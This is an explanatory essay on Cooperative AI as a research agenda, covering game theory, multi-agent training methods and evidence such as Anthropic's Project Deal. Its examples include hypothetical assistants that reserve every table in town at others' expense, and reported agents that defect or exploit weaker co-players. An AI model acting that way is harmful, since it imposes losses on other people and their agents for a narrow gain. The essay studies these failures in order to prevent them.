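# Cooperation between separately trained AI agents: the case for Cooperative AI as a research agenda

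## The argument and the terms it uses

Cooperative AI is the study of how agents with different objectives can improve their joint welfare. The agents may be machines, people or organisations. The field draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It also draws on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs in a shared environment learn by trial and error from the rewards each receives. One argument for the field starts from a situation in which different parties train AI agents separately, for their own ends, and those agents then have to deal with one another.

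### Three premises and a conclusion

The argument takes up about half a paragraph in a paper on something more technical, an algorithm with which agents learn to reward each other for useful behaviour. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, observe that much research deals with single agents or with teams that share a goal, and then describe a future that would fit neither case. Set out in steps, their reasoning is this:

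1. Many learning agents with imperfectly aligned objectives may come to act, and to go on learning, in the same environment.
2. Nobody is likely to train all of them on one shared reward, because such training does not scale easily to large populations and because self-interested parties may not adopt it.
3. Agents that train separately, each for its own reward, often end in outcomes that are bad for all of them.

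Conclusion: researchers should find out whether, and how, such agents can cooperate while each still pursues its own objective.

Yang and colleagues do not number their premises, but the hedging comes from their paper. They describe a "possible future" without giving it a date or probability, and they write that central training "may not be adopted by self-interested parties". Their only strong word is "excluded", which they apply to central training on a global reward, and it is too strong for the reasons they give. A method that scales badly to large populations can still work for small ones, and parties who may refuse an arrangement may also accept it.

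The premises support the conclusion only when taken together. If one company trained every agent in an environment, it could give them all a common goal. And if separately trained agents reliably cooperated anyway, nobody would need a research programme to make them do so. The argument also assumes, though Yang and colleagues don't state it, that research done now would affect agents deployed later. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, give a reason to believe this: cooperation depends on existing vocabularies, norms and protocols, so a population of AI systems could get stuck in a poor arrangement early on.

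### Agents, policies and Markov games

In this literature, an *agent* is any system that observes, acts and receives rewards. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed, usually by assigning a probability to each available action. In current systems the policy is typically a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more probable.

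The standard model of several agents in one environment is the *Markov game*, also known as a stochastic game. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, define it for two players, and *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) has the version for any number. In a notation close to theirs, a Markov game is a tuple

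$$\mathcal{M} = \langle n, S, \{A_i\}, T, \{r_i\}, \{O_i\}, \gamma \rangle$$

where

- $n$ is the number of agents and $S$ the set of states the environment can be in;
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$;
- $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the actions of all agents;
- $r_i$ is the reward function of agent $i$, which again depends on the state and on everybody's actions;
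- $O_i$ determines what agent $i$ observes of the state, which may be only a part of it;
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

At each step every agent receives its observation and picks an action from its policy $\pi_i$. The joint action $\vec a_t$ then moves the environment to a new state and produces one reward for each agent. The *return* of agent $i$ is the discounted sum of its rewards, and its expected value is

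$$V_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,2} + \cdots \big],$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that agent $i$ receives at step $t$.

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the default in Leibo and colleagues' experiments, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now.

Each agent's return depends on everyone's policy, so it can fall even if the agent's own policy stays the same. The index on $r_i$ is also important because it allows each agent to have a different reward. If all agents receive the same reward $R$, they form a team. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes this case as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). A team has an optimal joint policy, the one with the highest value, even if finding it is very hard.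 When rewards differ, the joint policy that is best for one agent may be poor for another, so "optimal" no longer identifies a single joint policy.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists use two other standards instead. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, such that no player can raise its own return by changing its own policy alone:

$$V_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \geq V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i,$$

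where $\pi_{-i}^*$ stands for the policies of all the others. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Nothing guarantees that an equilibrium leaves no Pareto improvements to be had, and the prisoner's dilemma is the textbook case where it does leave one. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing the other's choice. In each cell A's payoff comes first:

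| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A gains exactly 1 by defecting whatever B does, getting 0 instead of −1 if B cooperates and −2 instead of −3 if B defects. In either case, A's defection lowers B's payoff by exactly 2. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and receive −2. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. Mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement that raises each player's payoff by 1, but neither player can bring it about alone, and a player who cooperates while the other defects drops to −3.

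Learning experiments usually repeat the game. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used a version in which each agent sees what both did in the previous round before it chooses again, and Yang and colleagues adopted it. If the game never ends and the discount factor is 0.99, two agents that always cooperate have a return of −100 each, and two that always defect have −200 each. Repetition lets a player answer defection with defection, as in tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in the repeated game, but it need not be the only one.

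The prisoner's dilemma belongs to a wider class, the *social dilemmas*, in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off than cooperation would. Leibo and colleagues define the class for two players through four payoffs: $R$, the reward for mutual cooperation; $P$, the punishment for mutual defection; $S$, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector; and $T$, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator. Three inequalities must hold:

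$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S.$$

The last condition rules out games in which the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. The players must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed ($T > R$), fear ($P > S$) or both. With $R = -1$, $P = -2$, $S = -3$ and $T = 0$, all the conditions hold and both motives are present. Other games in the class have only one motive. In Chicken, a player defects out of greed but would rather cooperate than defect against a defector. In Stag Hunt, a player has reason to defect only if they expect the other to defect.

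Leibo and colleagues point out that a single choice between two options is a crude model of cooperation. In real dilemmas, people cooperate through long courses of action, to varying degrees, and with partial knowledge of what others are doing. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. To test whether a Markov game contains a social dilemma, they play cooperative and defecting policies against one another, enter the resulting returns in a two-by-two table, and check the same inequalities. To classify the policies, someone has to choose a cut-off on some measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks its rival.

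### The Escape Room

Yang and colleagues devised a second small game that separates the size of the joint gain from who gets it, two things that are combined in the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents begin at a start position in a room with a lever and a door. An agent that goes through the door receives +10 and ends the episode, but the door opens only while the other agent pulls the lever. An agent receives −1 for pulling the lever or for going to the door while nobody pulls it, and 0 for staying put. An episode lasts at most five steps. The best joint result is 9, the sum of +10 for the agent that leaves and −1 for the agent at the lever.

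If the game is reduced to a single simultaneous move, its only equilibrium is for both agents to stay where they are and receive 0. Pulling the lever always yields −1 and staying always yields 0, so an agent that cares only about its own reward never pulls. Since neither agent pulls, walking to the door also yields −1.

The escape would raise the total from 0 to 9, but it isn't a Pareto improvement, because the agent at the lever ends with −1 instead of 0. It becomes one if the winner transfers more than 1 and less than 10 to the other agent. A transfer of 2, for example, would leave them with +1 and +8. The game also doesn't meet the inequalities of Leibo and colleagues if pulling the lever counts as cooperation and heading for the door as defection. Each agent gets −1 whether both pull the lever or both head for the door, so $R > P$ fails. Cooperation here means that the agents do different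 things. The two games therefore pose different problems for anyone trying to fix them, because both players in the prisoner's dilemma can gain from the same act, while one agent in the Escape Room must do a job at a loss.

### From common interest to conflict

Dafoe and colleagues sort situations along a range, and both games lie in the middle of it. At one end are games of *pure common interest*, where whatever is better for one player is better for all. At the other are games of *pure conflict*, such as chess, where one side gains only what the other loses, so there is no room for cooperation. Everything in between is a *mixed-motive* game. In their traffic example, a driver wants to cross several busy lanes. Another driver would make room, but only if sure that the first will keep moving and not stay in front. Both could gain, but each has something to lose by trusting the other.

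Pure conflict is rare among possible games. If we consider only how each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games with two players and two actions each, and Dafoe and colleagues report that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. With a third player, pure conflict almost disappears, because two players can usually gain by cooperating against the third. Counting possible games is weak evidence about which games agents will actually meet, but Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is rare there too. Machine learning research nonetheless gave conflict more attention than other fields did. In a rough keyword count, they found that around 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent for economics and 4 per cent for other multi-agent research.

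### Who sees what in training

The premise about shared rewards turns on how training works, and in particular on who has access to which information. Amato divides the methods into three groups:

| Arrangement | What training can use | What an agent uses when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully centralised | The observations and actions of all agents | The observations of all agents |
| Centralised training, decentralised execution | Anything the trainer can get, such as the full state or the other agents' policies | Its own observations only |
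| Decentralised | Each learner's own observations, actions and rewards | Its own observations only |

A fully centralised system is in effect one large agent. It needs fast and reliable communication while it runs, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents it controls. *ACPO* (2026) adds that central control does not suit many real systems, such as power grids and traffic signals.

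Centralised training with decentralised execution is the most common approach to training teams of agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes a typical form. During training, a "critic" network receives the full state and every agent's actions and estimates the expected return. These estimates guide the updates to each agent's policy. After training, the critic is discarded and each agent acts on its own observations. Amato writes that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the approach, and he includes any method that trains agents using information they will lack during execution.

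Decentralised training has no such phase. The simplest method is to let each agent run an ordinary single-agent algorithm. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting agents *independent* learners. Each treats the other as part of the environment and ignores that the other is learning too. Foerster and colleagues use the term "naive" learners.

The argument of Yang and colleagues involves both access to information and the training objective, which can vary independently. A central trainer could see everything and still train each agent for its own reward; the critic in the textbook's formula has an index for the agent whose return it estimates. Agents could also learn separately and all receive the same reward. Yang and colleagues rule out the combination of central training and a global reward. They use "decentralised training" to mean that each agent optimises its own parameters and nobody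 designs any agent to maximise the collective result. The distinction between information and objective matters for judging their premise, because a firm might agree to share training data with a rival and still refuse to adopt the rival's goals.

A global reward gives each agent the sum of all the agents' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma this sum is −2 if both cooperate, −3 if one defects and −4 if both do. Each agent therefore gains 1 by cooperating, whatever the other does, which removes the dilemma. In the Escape Room the agent at the lever would receive the full 9, but the agents would still have to settle which of them pulls it. Failing to do so would be what Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call *miscoordination*, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. They use *conflict* for failures between agents whose goals differ.

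### Horizontal and vertical problems

Dafoe and colleagues define "Cooperative AI" narrowly, to keep it distinct from "beneficial" or "trustworthy" AI. They use it to mean AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. This includes cooperation among machines, among people, and between the two, and they organise the work around understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The separately trained agents that Yang and colleagues discuss are one part of this field. In a later agenda, *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), Conitzer and Oesterheld focus more closely on that part. They aim for a game theory suited to advanced AI agents, which differ in some ways from the players that game theorists traditionally study.

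The field closest to Cooperative AI is AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system's preferences match what its principal intends. Dafoe and colleagues call this a *vertical* problem because there is one principal, whose wishes take priority over the machine's. They see *horizontal* problems, where several principals have interests that all deserve weight, as the core of Cooperative AI. Unlike alignment research, Cooperative AI takes preferences as given and studies what their holders can achieve together.

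Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. Suppose A and B in the prisoner's dilemma are perfectly aligned agents and the payoffs are exactly what their principals care about. Each agent serves its principal by defecting, so each principal ends up with −2. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning agents with different actors cannot prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge.

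The dependence also runs the other way. All the definitions above measure success by the agents' rewards, but a reward is only a proxy for what a principal wants. If the proxy is poor, two agents can each improve from −2 to −1 while their principals gain nothing, or lose.

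## Will many learning agents with different objectives share an environment?

The first premise combines three claims: many agents will share an environment, their objectives will be imperfectly aligned, and they will keep learning while they share it. Yang and colleagues offer no evidence for any of these claims. Later authors have tried to supply some, and their evidence is stronger for the first two claims than for the third.

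### Many agents in one place

Hammond and colleagues expect interacting agents to become common because technical progress and publicity keep driving adoption. They also argue that agents that act on their own and adapt as they go have a competitive edge over systems that don't adapt or that keep a human in the loop. The more widely people deploy such agents, the more often the agents will meet. Copying also encourages wide deployment, because a developer can spread the huge cost of training one model over millions of running instances.

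Even widely deployed agents may not interact with each other, though. A shopping agent that reads a website made for people, for example, doesn't encounter another agent. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) observed in *Magentic Marketplace* that this was still normal in October 2025. Companies had built agents for consumers, such as OpenAI's Operator, and agents that help businesses answer customers, such as Amazon's Rufus, but each was designed to deal with a human. Bansal and colleagues see an opportunity to make money by connecting the two kinds of agent. A business may not list every configuration of a product on its website, and a customer who wants an unlisted one has to phone. A shopping agent could ask the business's agent at almost no cost, and both the customer and the business would gain from the sale.

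Several companies have already built the infrastructure for this. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents exchange messages directly, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. Google also worked with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, to develop a protocol for payments by agents. These protocols show that large firms expect agents to trade, or want to be ready if they do, but not how much trade there is. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) therefore goes too far in taking A2A and MCP, along with the rapid spread of agents, as signs of the "inevitable emergence" of a new economic layer.

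Few learning agents with different objectives seem to share an environment so far. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals from a philanthropic funder, describes most current cases as teams of agents run by a single principal. Systems with several principals are only beginning to appear. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced the same call, worth up to $10 million, and predicted that millions of agents from different organisations would "soon" interact. In September, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* also used the word "soon". All three organisations fund or carry out research on the problem, so they have some reason to present it as close. Their admission that it has mostly not arrived is therefore stronger evidence than their forecast that it will. None of them gives a figure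 for how often agents from different firms now interact.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to a measurement. For one week in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees had Claude models buy and sell personal belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without human approval. More than 500 items were on offer, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then exchanged the actual goods.

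In this experiment, agents acting for different people shared an environment, with real property at stake. But the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic notes that it didn't make the market especially competitive. Every agent also ran on a model from the same developer, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents trained by rival firms.

Bansal and colleagues simulated a market in which assistant agents represent customers and service agents represent businesses such as Mexican restaurants. At first, an assistant doesn't know who can fill its order or at what price, and a business doesn't know the customer's budget, so the agents have to search and exchange messages before they propose an order or pay. The best models came close to the maximum possible welfare, but only when search worked perfectly, and results got much worse as the market grew. The customers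 and businesses were synthetic, so the results show what current models can do in such a market, not whether anyone will set one up.

### Could one system dominate?

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that researchers should take seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could first appear as a "patchwork" of less general agents that pass tasks to one another. They define AGI as a system able to do any task that humans routinely do. Most safety work assumes instead that AGI would arrive as one system from one developer. If that system did all the work, there would be no population of agents to worry about.

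In one example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Agent A receives the request and sends agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A writes the summary.

Tomašev and colleagues expect this mainly because of cost. For most tasks, the extra quality of the best model isn't worth its price, so businesses pick a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still undercut them slightly. How quickly a network of agents grows would then depend on how hard they are to connect. The network would stay sparse if deployment remained expensive, but it could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it if common protocols brought the cost close to zero. They give no date, and they say their framework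 concerns a future network, not the present one.

Part of their case is already out of date. They point to gaps in single models' abilities and cite a time horizon below three hours for most of them on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), the evaluation organisation METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. As single models get better at long tasks, there is less need to combine several, and the forecast depends more on cost.

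A forecast that there will be many agents could be correct without those agents having different objectives. Agents A to D might all work for one analyst who wants one report, which would make them a team. Tomašev and colleagues leave open whether agents will coordinate through markets or in tightly aligned groups, and only markets would clearly give them different objectives.

But the objection has a similar gap, because a dominant model would leave as many principals as before. If one company's model replaced all the others, people and firms would still use it for their own ends, and two instances of it could still negotiate against each other, as the Claude agents did in Project Deal. The premise would fail if there were a dominant principal, or if the dominant developer trained all its agents for their users' joint welfare, which the next section discusses.

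### Faithful agents with different principals

Two agents can want the same thing and still have different objectives. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two players who both want a prize that only one can have. Their preferences over outcomes are symmetric, whereas teammates who win or lose together have identical preferences. If each rival has an assistant that perfectly reflects their wishes, the assistants will have conflicting objectives too.

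Suppose two such assistants, A and B, have principals who both want the last free table at a restaurant. The table is worth 10 to A's principal and 4 to B's, and going without is worth 0 to either. If the only thing to settle is who gets the table, this is pure conflict, and better alignment can't help because each assistant is already doing exactly what its principal wants.

Nearly all of the 144 two-player games that Dafoe and colleagues count contain some common interest, which suggests that games of pure conflict are unusual. They add that even a game of pure conflict can acquire some common interest once one player can give something up to benefit the other, for example by paying them. Suppose the table is worth 10 to A and 4 to B, and B's assistant has got it first. If A's assistant buys it for 6, A ends up with 4 instead of 0, and B with 6 instead of 4. Any price between 4 and 10 makes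 both better off, though no price would if the table were worth 10 to each of them. The assistants still disagree about the price, and a deal can fail because each holds out for a better one.

More often the damage comes from how the agents compete. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. They describe one such assistant. With two, the situation can turn into the prisoner's dilemma. Let each assistant either book a single table, which counts as cooperating, or reserve everything it can, which counts as defecting. Score each principal's evening by how far it falls short of a free choice up to the last minute:

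- If both book one table, each principal gets a good dinner but has to choose in advance. Each loses 1.
- If only A reserves everything, A's principal loses nothing and B's finds no table, a loss of 3.
- If both reserve everything, each finds that the other holds many of the places it wanted. Each loses 2.

These numbers are illustrative and match the payoffs of the earlier game, so each assistant again serves its principal best by defecting. Two flawless assistants therefore leave each principal with −2, although both principals could have had −1 if the assistants had cooperated. Making either assistant more faithful to its principal would not change this result.

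How far apart do the principals have to be for this to happen? Suppose each cares somewhat about the other and counts the other's payoff at a weight $w$ next to their own. Defecting gains a principal 1 and costs the other 2, so it remains attractive as long as

$$1 - 2w > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad w < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Faithful assistants will still defect even when their principals care about each other, with each counting the other's losses at 40 per cent of their own. "Imperfectly aligned" is therefore an easy condition to meet, and agents that represent different people or firms will usually meet it.

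In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, who researches cooperation between AI systems, acknowledged that some interactions between AI systems have low stakes. Others could have very high stakes. If governments come to rely on AI systems for some of their decisions, those systems will take part in conflicts between governments. Hammond and colleagues note that companies already sell planning tools based on language models to armed forces. Two rival states are unlikely to have identical objectives, however well each state's AI system serves it.

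### Copies of a few base models

Only a few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models, and Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar ones. Schmidt Sciences, citing Conitzer and Oesterheld, notes that agents can be copied, and that properties like this complicate familiar approaches to trust and commitment but also make new ones possible. One objection is that if most agents are near-copies of one another, their choices will be correlated, and perhaps they will cooperate for that reason alone.

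The reasoning goes like this. An agent in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma knows that its co-player is very similar to itself. It concludes that whatever it chooses, the other will probably choose as well, so it is really choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Douglas Hofstadter named this *superrationality*, and philosophers discuss it under the heading of evidential decision theory. How similar must the players be? Let $p$ be the probability that the co-player makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. The expected payoffs are

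$$\text{cooperate: } -1 \cdot p - 3(1-p) = 2p - 3, \qquad \text{defect: } -2 \cdot p + 0 \cdot (1-p) = -2p.$$

Cooperation has a higher expected payoff than defection when $p$ is greater than 3/4. With $p = 0.9$, for instance, the expected payoff is −1.2 for cooperation and −1.8 for defection.

Whether an agent should reason this way is disputed. The agent's choice is evidence about what its copy will do, but it doesn't cause the copy to do it. Someone who treats the copy's move as already settled can object that defecting still gains 1 whatever that move is. Experiments give some support to the weaker claim that similarity can help agents cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that see a single number indicating how similar they are to each other. The paper proves that this allows the same cooperative outcomes as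 letting the agents see each other completely, and simple machine-learning methods learned to cooperate in its experiments. Agents of rival firms would need a way to obtain that number and a reason to trust it.

Agents built on the same base model can also behave differently after further training. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5 in simulated traffic. They trained one copy further on American rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which they took to require pulling over to the left. The specialised copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenarios, while the unspecialised model failed in 2. The researchers chose the conflicting rules on purpose, so the failure rate isn't an estimate for real deployments. But a modest amount of extra training made the two copies incompatible, and firms routinely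 adapt base models to their own purposes.

Copies can also share a tendency to defect. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which separate populations of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini agents played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, with later agents inheriting successful strategies. The Claude population cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. GPT-4 started at around 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini was often below 60 per cent. The agents in each population shared a base model, so the differences between populations suggest that a shared model is not enough for cooperation.

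In many dealings, "the same choice" has no clear meaning, because a buyer and a seller who run on one model have opposite roles and different information. Project Deal is one example. Anthropic ran three further versions of the market alongside the real one, and in two of them it randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. The stronger agents took advantage of the weaker ones even though both came from one developer. Another result gives the objection some support. Participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively got no significantly better prices once Anthropic allowed for their higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered more than the principal's instructions, as one would expect if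 copies behave alike whoever they work for.

Correlation does harm in some games. If two agents in the Escape Room always make the same move, they will both pull the lever or both walk to the door, and neither will get out. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. Every model Bansal and colleagues tested tended to accept the first proposal it received, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times more advantage than offering better quality. A seller that discovers such a bias can use it against every customer whose agent has it.

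### Frozen weights

Yang and colleagues had in mind agents that update their parameters as they interact. But developers typically fix a language model's weights before releasing it, and its conversations don't change them. So the claim that agents will "continually learn" in a shared environment, taken literally, doesn't describe most agents now in use.

An agent with a fixed policy can still change its behaviour, because the policy responds to what the agent observes. Through *in-context learning*, language models can pick up patterns in the text in front of them, such as the record of a negotiation so far, and act on them without any change to their weights. In one Project Deal exchange, a seller's agent asked $75 for a folding bike. The buyer's agent pointed out that the bike needed repairs and offered $55, and they settled on $65. Hammond and colleagues add that people revise an agent's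 prompts and the software around it, which can change its behaviour faster than retraining would.

Learning also happens between versions. Developers replace models, and users abandon them, based on how well they perform after release. Suppose assistants that reserve every table in town please their users more than restrained ones do. Users switch to them, developers take this into account when they train the next version, and after a few rounds most assistants hoard tables, even though none changed its weights while deployed. Hammond and colleagues compare this to natural selection, except that developers can change an artificial agent far faster than evolution changes an animal.

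Neither process quite matches what Yang and colleagues describe. An agent loses what it learns in context when the conversation ends, unless it has some form of memory. A developer learns from a great many interactions between versions, so a single co-player has little influence on what the developer learns. These differences matter less for the problem than for some proposed solutions. Two assistants with frozen weights can be stuck at −2 each as firmly as two that are still learning, because their earlier training put them there. But a method that works by influencing a co-player's next update won't work on a co-player that doesn't update.

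Freezing can also leave an agent open to exploitation. In the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent frozen into always cooperating gets a return of −300 against a co-player that has learned to always defect, while the co-player gets 0. A frozen tit-for-tat policy does much better. A co-player gets −198 if it always defects against tit-for-tat and −100 if it always cooperates, so one that learns from experience has good reason to cooperate.

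## Why training all agents on one shared reward is unlikely

Yang and colleagues argue that nobody is likely to train a whole population of agents on one global reward, because the method doesn't scale easily and self-interested parties may refuse it. Algorithms that predate their paper weaken the objection about scaling. The objection about refusal is stronger, and it applies even when there are only two agents.

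### A trainer who sees everything

A trainer can see every agent's data without giving the agents a shared reward. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, introduced MADDPG, an algorithm with an all-seeing trainer and separate rewards. Each agent $i$ has its own critic, which estimates that agent's return from the observations and actions of all $N$ agents. In the version for policies that choose actions at random, training moves the agent's parameters $\theta_i$ in the direction

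$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\; Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)\right].$$

Here $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes, $\mathbf{x}$ is information about the state (for instance, all agents' observations), and $Q_i$ is the critic's estimate. The gradient of the logarithm is the change that makes action $a_i$ more probable, and $Q_i$ sets the size of that change.

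The extra information makes learning more stable. When an agent learns only from its own data, the same action can have different results later in training because its co-players have changed. A critic that receives every agent's action avoids this problem, because once those actions are given, the probabilities of what happens next don't depend on the agents' policies.

But this information doesn't align the agents' interests. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a perfect critic for either agent would assign defecting a higher value than cooperating, whatever the other agent does, so training pushes both towards defection.

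Lowe and colleagues note that agents trained with their method, MADDPG, can have any rewards, even conflicting ones. But one of their best-known tests, cooperative navigation, gives all agents the same reward. The agents have to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding, and *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) found that the released code shares even the collision penalty among them. Amato writes that MADDPG is no longer widely used, though many later methods have adopted its centralised critic.

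### Ten agents with five actions each

A single learner that controls ten agents with five actions each has $5^{10}$ = 9,765,625 joint actions to compare in every state, and with twenty agents it has about 95 trillion.

If the ten agents instead learn separately from one shared reward, each has only five actions to compare, but none can tell how much its own action contributed to the reward. In a simpler case, each agent picks 0 or 1 at random, and all of them receive a reward of 1 only if every agent picks 1. A simple policy-gradient learner changes its policy only after a rewarded episode, and on average only one episode in 1,024 is rewarded. Lowe and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the chance of a policy update in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents.

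*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes two effects of this confusion on a team. An agent may be rewarded for something a teammate did out of its sight, and learn to repeat whatever it was doing at the time. It may also become "lazy". In the paper's example, two footballers learn from the number of goals their team scores. The weaker player's shots lead to worse results on average than the stronger player's, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

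Their remedy, value decomposition networks (VDN), assumes that the value of a joint action is roughly a sum with one term for each agent:

$$Q\big((h^1, \dots, h^N), (a^1, \dots, a^N)\big) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(h^i, a^i),$$

where $h^i$ is the history of what agent $i$ has observed. Ten agents with five actions now need 50 values per state instead of 9,765,625. Training compares the sum with the team's results and passes the error back into each term, so nobody has to work out individual rewards. The sum is largest when each term is largest, which means that each agent can choose its own best action without consulting the others.

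The prisoner's dilemma with a global reward fits this form exactly. If each agent values cooperating at −1 and defecting at −2, the two agents' values add up to the true totals of −2 when both cooperate, −3 when one defects, and −4 when both defect.

*QMIX* (2018) allows more than plain addition. A mixing network combines the agents' values into a team value $Q_{tot}$, in a way that can depend on the state. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) gives the one condition it has to meet:

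$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Raising one agent's value never lowers the team's, so each agent can still pick its own best action. The condition also means that the ranking of an agent's actions can't depend on what the others are choosing at the same moment.

The Escape Room breaks this condition if the agents make a single simultaneous move. An agent should go to the door if the other pulls the lever, and pull the lever if the other goes to the door. If VDN is fitted to all nine combinations of lever, door and staying put, weighted equally, the best fit gives about 2.9 to each of the four combinations in which neither agent stays put. The true total for those four is 9 when the agents split up and −2 when they choose the same action. Further training may break the tie, because the agents will then try some combinations more often than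 others, but the fitted values don't favour splitting up.

MAPPO also avoids listing joint actions. It adapts PPO, a standard algorithm for training single agents, by giving it a critic that takes the global state as input and estimates how good that state is. The estimate is one number, however many joint actions there are. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) tested PPO on four sets of cooperative tasks, including StarCraft battles and the card game Hanabi. With little tuning, PPO's final results were competitive with those of methods that reuse old experience. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that newer methods such as MAPPO often outperform MADDPG.

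The exponential growth in joint actions is a problem for one way of training agents centrally, and engineers have had ways around it since 2017. Yang and colleagues cite VDN and QMIX as examples of the option they exclude, and Sunehag co-wrote both their paper and the VDN paper.

Part of the scaling argument still holds. Suppose a thousand agents are each trained on the sum of all their rewards, and these rewards vary independently and by similar amounts. The sum then has a thousand times the variance of one agent's reward, so an agent needs about a thousand times as many episodes to detect the effect of its own action. A critic that takes every agent's actions as input can remove much of this noise, but someone has to collect that information from all thousand agents. The extra training or data collection is substantial, though it grows far more slowly than $5^N$.

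Collecting the data requires access to every agent during training. That is simple for one firm training a fixed team in a simulator. It is much harder when agents from many firms come and go, and an agent may meet co-players that did not exist when it was trained. Divided ownership contributes to this difficulty as much as the number of agents does.

### What central training gains in practice

The evidence is mixed on whether central training produces much better teams, even when the agents' interests coincide, so principals may not have a strong reason to overcome these difficulties.

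Sunehag and colleagues compared nine designs in two-player mazes where each agent saw only a small area around itself. The designs with value decomposition clearly beat both independent learners and a learner that treated the two players as one large agent, which consistently failed on these fairly simple tasks. Central information helped only when the algorithm divided up the learning problem.

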